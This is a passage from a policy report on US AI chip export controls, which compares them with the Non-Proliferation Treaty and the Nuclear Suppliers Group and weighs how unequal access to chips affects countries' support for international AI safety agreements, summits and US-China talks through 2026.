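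Fudan is a university and does not speak for the Chinese government. The government made its own offer in 2024, when the foreign ministry announced an AI "capacity-building" plan that promises developing countries help with infrastructure, training and models. The Diplomat argued that many would hesitate to accept, because Chinese chips were worse than American ones and in short supply, and a country that worked closely with Beijing might lose access to American chips.

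China's own draft export controls on AI also show the limits of its concern for other countries' sovereignty. Couldry and Mejias's account of data colonialism applies as much to a ByteDance data centre in Ceará as to a Microsoft one. A Brazilian official could therefore accept much of China's criticism of the United States and still have good reason not to depend on China instead.

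## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states and forbids all the others to acquire such weapons. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes worldwide limits on AI chips, 191 states have joined. Most of the world has therefore accepted an unequal system for a dangerous technology, although many governments have complained about it ever since. Supporters of a similar system for chips need to know what the members that gave up the right to nuclear weapons got in return.

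### The bargain in the treaty's text

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition, and no state that exploded its first device after the cutoff can qualify.

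The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspect all their nuclear material. It also bars every member from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the agency's safeguards cover it.

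In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and obliges members to help one another use it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The non-nuclear states' promise is much more precise than the nuclear states' promise. A non-nuclear state that secretly builds a bomb breaks Article II at once, and inspectors may catch it. Article VI, the disarmament pledge, has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but could not compel them to. Non-nuclear states cannot tighten the wording on their own, because Article VIII requires all five nuclear-weapon states to approve any amendment.

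The non-nuclear states once had some leverage. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995, a conference of the members made it permanent. The conference also adopted principles on disarmament and a stronger review process, but the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals.

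### India's case against "nuclear apartheid"

India never signed the treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more on 11 and 13 May 1998. Singh (1998), a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964, and India had sought outside security guarantees without success. Singh argued that the treaty's 1995 extension made five countries' nuclear arsenals permanently legitimate, and asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West.

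The word "apartheid" referred to who was protected by nuclear weapons as well as who had them. According to Singh, American, Russian, British and French weapons protected a zone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and the American deterrent also covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. India argued that either everyone should disarm or everyone was entitled to equal security.

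Singh's description of the treaty could be accurate and still not justify an Indian bomb. The magazine Himal Southasian argued that the threat to India had fallen because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved over the previous decade. It also argued that the tests contradicted India's long-held view of deterrence as "abhorrent". Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks, which did not make India safer.

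### The suppliers' group and India's exemption

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States, Canada and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on what they sell. Since 1992, members have generally refused major nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that does not accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members, and buyers outside it have no vote.

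In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. Supporters could say that inspectors now saw more of India's programme, but South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty to get the same right to trade. The exemption suggested that a large enough country could hold out and eventually get better terms.

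### The ban treaty and the 2026 Review Conference

Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to adopt a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members took nine decisions by consensus and agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed the trust fund that would pay for it.

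The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

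The treaty stays in force without such a document. States without nuclear weapons were not solely responsible for the failures, since the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did so in 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes all three failures as deadlocks over a single regional issue. Iran's complaint did concern the treaty's central bargain, though, because two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities that Iran, a non-nuclear member, had placed under safeguards. Western governments replied that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement.

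### How much the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to Asterisk, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, identified eight more countries that could have nuclear weapons by 1973. Of those eight, China, India and Israel have them now, South Africa built some and gave them up, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never had any.

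It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, because countries that did not want a bomb had little reason to stay out. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's tally of 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed constant, 11% of members and half of non-members would try within ten years. However, the matching cannot be exact, because governments hide their nuclear ambitions.

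The treaty most likely had an effect through inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Inspectors missed a covert programme in Iraq until the 1991 war because they mostly checked sites that governments had declared. Since then, they have also tried to establish that countries have no undeclared sites.

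Other causes mattered at least as much in some countries. American guarantees of protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for their own bombs, and American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Building a bomb was also expensive and did little for a country's economy. The treaty probably made secret programmes riskier and gave other states an agreed reason to punish them, but most of the countries that complied did not badly want nuclear weapons. By contrast, almost every government wants AI for its hospitals, companies and armed forces.

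### Chip controls compared with the treaty

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | States choose to join and may leave on three months' notice | One government's regulation, which also binds foreign companies |
| Top rank | Five states, fixed by a 1967 cut-off date | No fixed list; officials can add restrictions or negotiate exceptions |
| Promise by the weaker states | Not to acquire nuclear weapons | None in general, though some accept conditions in return for chips |
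| Promise by the stronger states | To negotiate disarmament | None |
| Inspection | An international agency | American officials, with reports from sellers and operators |
| Access | A right to peaceful technology | A licence that the US government may refuse |

The chip controls are much more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than like the treaty, but they had less international agreement behind them. The group's 48 members decide by consensus, whereas the United States decided on the chip controls by itself.

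A treaty member that buys centrifuges from a smuggler has broken its word, and other members can cite this when they impose sanctions. China has never promised not to build AI chips, so Huawei breaks no agreement by making them. The United States can refuse to sell and can punish companies under its own law, but it cannot cite a rule that China accepted.

The chip ranking is easier to change than the treaty's categories. India cannot become a recognised nuclear-weapon state without a treaty amendment that all five existing ones would have to approve, whereas Washington freed Poland from its planned chip cap by dropping the Diffusion Rule. The same flexibility let the US government add Brazil to a restricted group with three days' notice.

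### How chips differ from uranium

Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both difficult to make, easy to count and useful for civilian and military purposes. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are even easier to control, because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

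AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disagrees, arguing that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. As a description of the next few years this goes too far, since Huawei makes so little computing power compared with Nvidia. The article is on firmer ground when it says that better algorithms can substitute for chips. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has changed little in decades, but the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months by Egan's estimate. After four years it would be 1/64 of the original amount:

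10²⁶ ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A cluster of 760 H100s, the most that a data centre may supply to Chinese customers without a licence, could do that in about two months. Suppliers therefore cannot set a permanent limit at one capability, as the treaty did with the bomb.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly clear line between civilian and military use. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that the United States can therefore supply reactor fuel to nearly 50 countries under arrangements that aim to prevent proliferation. By contrast, the same H100 chip can read medical scans and help train a cyberweapon. Limiting the size of clusters is the nearest equivalent to limiting enrichment, but a large hospital system may also need a large cluster.

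AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how its military value grows. Even a few crude bombs change how other states treat their owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality and the number of chips running it. A country with 50,000 chips is better off than one with 5,000, so no number of chips is enough in the way that a small arsenal is.

Finally, chips go out of date within years. Belfield sees this as useful for enforcement, because a country that breaks an agreement cannot rely on its stockpile for long. For the same reason, a single delivery is worth much less to a country buying chips than a dependable promise of continued supply, which no American rule provides.

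### "Chips for Peace" and the missing half of the bargain

Several proposals would add obligations for powerful states and benefits for the rest. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under its proposal, member states would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most other states that accepted the terms could join. Countries receiving benefits could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved chips for running them, training and cash.

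This is closer to a bargain than the present controls. The United States would have to regulate OpenAI and Google as well as limit sales to other countries, and countries without frontier developers would help write the terms from the start.

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" copies Article III more directly. An international AI agency would check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly, and chip-making states would sell large quantities only to those that passed. Belfield concedes that the agreement, like the NPT, could be criticized for dividing countries unfairly. It would at least judge countries by their conduct rather than their loyalty, and Malaysia could pass that test just as Germany could. *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes softer penalties, starting with mandatory corrections and closer monitoring before a country lost anything.

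*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems with pooled money and distribute them to countries that private companies serve badly. Access could be a reward for joining an agreement on regulation or military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefit-sharing might also appeal to the leading states if it increased their share of the world market.

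O'Keefe points out that under any such scheme, a country might take the benefits, then leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights. India's use of the Canadian reactor shows that this can happen. Remote access avoids the problem but leaves the country exposed to American pressure. One compromise would be to give each member only a fallback cluster for essential services and provide everything else remotely. A country that left would then keep a cluster that was useful but far too small for frontier training.

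Enforcement against the strongest member would be harder still. Losing access to chips is a serious threat to Kenya or Poland, but not to the United States, whose companies design them. If the American government ignored the safety rules, the Netherlands could in theory withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold manufacturing, but both depend on the United States for their defence. The nuclear treaty has the same weakness, since nobody can force its five recognised nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

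Sharing may supply products without building ability. CNAS (2025) recommends helping partners to use AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for sovereign frontier compute. That could bring large benefits quickly, but it offers less than Article IV, which recognises a right to research and production as well as use. O'Keefe admits that some in the Global South feel that existing programmes of this kind, such as the IAEA's, have fallen short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. O'Keefe expects the scheme to be seriously weakened if China also builds an independent chip industry and does not join.

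### Which lessons carry over

The treaty suggests that many states will accept a lower status if they get security, useful technology and a promise of restraint from higher-status states. Under chip controls, some countries get technology, but none get a promise of restraint. A vague promise would cause trouble later, as Article VI did. The United States could instead accept obligations that others can check, such as opening its largest training clusters to the inspections it wants abroad, or letting each restriction expire after two years unless it publishes reasons for renewal.

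Independent inspectors would also be worth copying. The IAEA reserves some board seats for countries with advanced nuclear programmes and others for regions, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes, so powerful countries have influence without sole control. If a similar body had reviewed the decision to list Brazil as a diversion risk, the Commerce Department would have had to show it some evidence. Such a body would take time to build. The IAEA agreed on its model for full inspections more than a decade after its founding and strengthened it only after Iraq had deceived it.

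India's exemption is a warning that special deals, such as those with the Gulf states, can encourage other governments to hold out for better terms. Published conditions, open to any country that meets them, would give Malaysia a better reason to police its data centres.

The NPT's permanence is the feature least worth copying in an agreement on AI chips. A fixed list of privileged states made some sense for a weapon that has changed slowly, but a chip agreement should cover only the largest clusters and would need new thresholds every year or two. Those revisions would give weaker members regular chances to bargain, which the NPT's non-nuclear states largely lost when the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995.

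## Unequal access and support for international AI safety agreements

Under an international AI safety agreement, governments would have to accept rules they might prefer to avoid, such as inspections of data centres or limits on the largest training runs. A country that already needs American permission to buy chips may resent further restrictions. But it may also be more willing to sign, because it has more to gain from better access to chips.

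### What a government weighs before it joins

Suppose a government gives points to what it expects from joining: access to chips and models, extra safety, and standing, meaning fair treatment and a say in the rules. It must also judge how far to trust the stronger members to deliver the access they promise. It joins if:

trust × promised access + safety + standing > value of staying out

A country that stays out of an agreement avoids inspections and keeps whatever chips it can still get. It also benefits from any safety that other countries' caution provides. For a small country this benefit is large, so signing adds little to its safety.

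Export controls make staying out less attractive, but they can also reduce trust and standing. Either effect can win, as these invented numbers show.

| | No controls | Controls, few alternatives | Controls, good alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised access | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Trust that it will arrive | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Safety | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standing | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Total value of joining | 65 | 55 | 30 |
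| Value of staying out | 70 | 45 | 60 |
| Decision | Stays out | Joins | Stays out |

When a government has few alternatives, the controls lower the value of staying out by 25 points and the value of joining by only 10, so it signs. The government in the last column can rent chips elsewhere and run open-weight models, so the controls lower its value of staying out by only 10 points. It has also seen Washington change the rules at three days' notice and no longer trusts promises much.

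A government that signs an agreement under pressure may later leave it. If Chinese chips became easy to buy around 2030, and this raised the value of staying out from 45 to 60, the government in the middle column would have a reason to leave.

Under the current American controls, Malaysia cannot end its licence requirement by signing a safety agreement, because no agreement with that effect exists. The requirement makes chips harder to get whether or not Malaysia supports safety rules, so for now it can affect Malaysia's decision to support them mainly by damaging trust.

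### How many countries have to sign

If only a few states can build frontier AI, an agreement among them might be enough. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind notable models, and a 2026 PBS News piece is titled *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation*. A small group can also agree more easily. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, but fifty would all accept it only about 8%.

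Some supporters of tight controls want to keep the group small for this reason. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes their fear that a race among three or more powers would leave everyone less opportunity for testing than the current race between two.

The opposing view is that the group of capable developers will grow anyway. At Egan's rate of progress, by 2030 about 5,000 H100s could take three months to train a model matching what officials expected from a whole frontier cluster in early 2026. Poland had roughly that many advanced chips in early 2025. A two-state agreement to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading would therefore cover most capable developers for only a few years.

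Countries that never build a frontier model could also undo an agreement. If China has about two million H100-equivalents and a tenth of the world's compute, the countries outside the United States and China have about 3.6 million, enough for eleven frontier clusters of the size officials expected for early 2026. Many of those chips belong to American companies and are scattered over dozens of countries, but a developer trying to escape a limit would need only one willing host. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, chips and memory that a builder outside the agreement would want. A company that ignored the rules could also carry on as long as customers abroad paid for its models.

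*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes bilateral from multilateral agreements. Two states could bargain over training limits, export controls and mutual checks, while a multilateral treaty would need a body with authority to inspect sites in all its member states. That body could not enter a data centre in a country that had refused to join.

The number of countries an AI safety agreement needs depends on the rule. The United States and China can agree between themselves to keep humans in charge of military strikes. A limit on the largest training runs would also need the main chip suppliers and the countries with the biggest data centres, perhaps fifteen or twenty states in all. A permanent ban on an AI capability would eventually need nearly every country. Much of the dispute over how many countries are needed goes away once the two sides say which rule they have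 in mind. Most safety proposals concern limits on training runs, which would need the support of several countries that the United States now restricts under export controls.

### Certification as a route to chips

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making access a reward for good regulation. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforced them, leaving the supervision of companies to national governments. Certified countries would refuse to sell AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries, or to import goods made with AI from them.

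The proposal borrows from existing bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers in those countries with more suspicion. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in 2022, tightened its enforcement and left in 2024. Its government knew what it had to fix, but Brazil's government does not know what it would have to fix to change its place on the American chip list.

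In terms of the earlier example, certification makes staying out worse without reducing trust as much, because the conditions are public and apply to everyone. Belfield relies on access to advanced chips as the incentive to join a similar agreement. Trager and colleagues add a second incentive, the ban on imports, which would still work on a country that could make its own chips.

The inducement would fail if certified countries could still be refused chips. The scheme Trager and colleagues propose excludes military AI, but fear of military use is one of the main American reasons for the controls. Malaysia could meet every civilian standard and still be refused a licence because officials suspected that the chips would be diverted to China's army. Washington would have to promise certified countries a licence except in narrow, stated cases, and so give up some of the discretion it has just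 extended.

American officials have used chips as an inducement before, though not mainly for safety. Heim and O'Keefe also suggested asking buyer countries to set up national AI safety institutes and to hold their companies to commitments such as those of the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code for AI developers. The terms announced for the Gulf states instead cover chip security, checks on customers and investment in the United States. According to Fudan University, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the withdrawn draft rule of March 2026 could help prevent chips from spreading. But he worried that its worldwide requirements were meant to gain leverage over allies rather than to improve security. A government that suspects this will expect further demands after it has met the existing ones.

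### The declarations of Paris and New Delhi

There was no sign at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that a low rank in the US export tiers had made governments unwilling to discuss safety. The United States had published its three tiers only a month before, yet China, in Tier 3, and India and Brazil, in Tier 2, were among the roughly 60 countries that signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

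Neither refusal was about a shortage of chips. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence of hostility to safety rules.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the summit's declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it is voluntary.

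The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept if an agreement required real sacrifices. A country with no frontier developer gives up nothing by calling for trustworthy AI, and the two texts also included promises of wider access, which such countries want. China's record is slightly more informative. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, even though the United States had angered it by tightening chip controls two weeks earlier.

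### United Nations bodies and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all member states can take part. The panel can assess evidence but cannot impose rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

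Poorer countries took part willingly. These bodies offer them standing, which chip controls damage more than anything else these countries weigh when deciding whether to support an agreement. But the bodies do not offer chips, and a panel without powers cannot limit what American or Chinese companies build.

China has tried to attract the same countries with its own organisation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered there. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips as an obstacle. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart over the following year.

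The Chinese offer suits a government that wants cheap models and a say in decisions. It has the same weakness as an American promise, because Beijing has few chips to spare and has drafted its own export controls on AI. Membership would also be weak evidence that a country supports safety, since it might join for training and investment and accept safety rules only as part of the package.

Besides declining to join, the United States will press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to a White House official cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The United States has the most compute and has been the most consistent opponent of international rules, as one would expect if limits on frontier AI constrain the leader most. Countries with less compute have good reason to welcome such limits, at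 least until they get close to the threshold themselves. They have more to fear from rules on tracking chips and inspecting data centres, which would apply to them at once.

### Chips and safety at the Trump-Xi meetings

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that after the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they had signed nothing on AI and the licensed chips were not being shipped.

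China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's list of results from Xi's visit to Washington that month, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), does not mention chips, although the dialogue would have been a natural place to exchange them for safety commitments. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. During the visit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human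 control’* (2026).

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is the best available test of whether new controls make safety talks fail. The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

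Bessent treated the understanding on military AI as separate from chip exports. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on this. The United States does not seem to have given China access to better chips in return for the understanding, or to have obtained a promise to limit frontier training in return for chips.

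Rivals seem able to agree on a shared danger even while one is restricting the other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, the United States extended its chip controls on China again.

But these promises require little of either government. Neither army wants a machine to start a war by itself, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. China would have to concede much more to accept a limit on training. It would have to stay below the limit while the United States restricted its supply of chips, and it could reasonably suspect that the limit served the same purpose as the export controls. The Shenzhen meeting does not show that China would accept such a limit.

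### The capability limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

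OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligence affects everyone, but it is a commitment among companies and gives other countries no part in setting the limits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its appeal to "every frontier lab". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI through a "national" lens as well as a commercial and a human one, and under the national lens it describes countries' growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A country with no prospect of developing such a system has the same stake in human control, but would have to hope that the companies or their governments represented its interests.

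Limits of this kind would soon need more parties to agree to them. If the leading companies stopped at some level of ability for two years, developers with about an eighth of the leaders' compute could reach that level by the end of the pause, at Egan's rate of progress. Chinese companies, which are up to nine months behind by Ahmed's estimate, would reach it well before then. The longer the leaders waited, the more companies they would need to persuade, including some in countries that had no say when the limits were set.

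Such countries might still support a ceiling, because it would let them catch up in models even if they never caught up in chips. But they would have less reason to respect it if American companies could raise it on their own whenever they felt ready.

### What governments said and what moved them

Governments have largely kept their complaints about access separate from their decisions about safety. Brazil, for example, signed the Paris statement despite its president's earlier complaints about the concentration of AI. No government at these summits and votes gave its lack of chips as the reason for refusing a safety text.

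In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment essay reported that critics of tight controls feared Emirati and Indian cooperation on AI safety "could quickly evaporate" if Washington restricted their access to chips. Soon afterwards the Diffusion Rule put both countries in Tier 2, which would have capped their chip imports, yet India co-chaired the Paris summit a month later and hosted the next one. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Washington dropped the caps before they took effect.

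Access has clearly mattered on chip security, the subject on which the United States has actually bargained, as G42's reported break with Huawei showed. But according to Emirati sources in the Carnegie essay, the Chinese government used the long wait for licences as evidence that the United States was an arrogant and unreliable partner.

Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 may be a harder test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. US support will be difficult to win because the White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to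 Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October.

Brazil and Indonesia are also in the G20, and both now need American licences for their chips. Independent checks could disadvantage them, because inspectors would need access to data centres they are trying to fill with customers. All three elements are obligations, so Britain would have to offer something in return. It does not control the supply of chips, but it could offer places on the inspection body and ask Washington to grant licences faster to countries that pass the checks.
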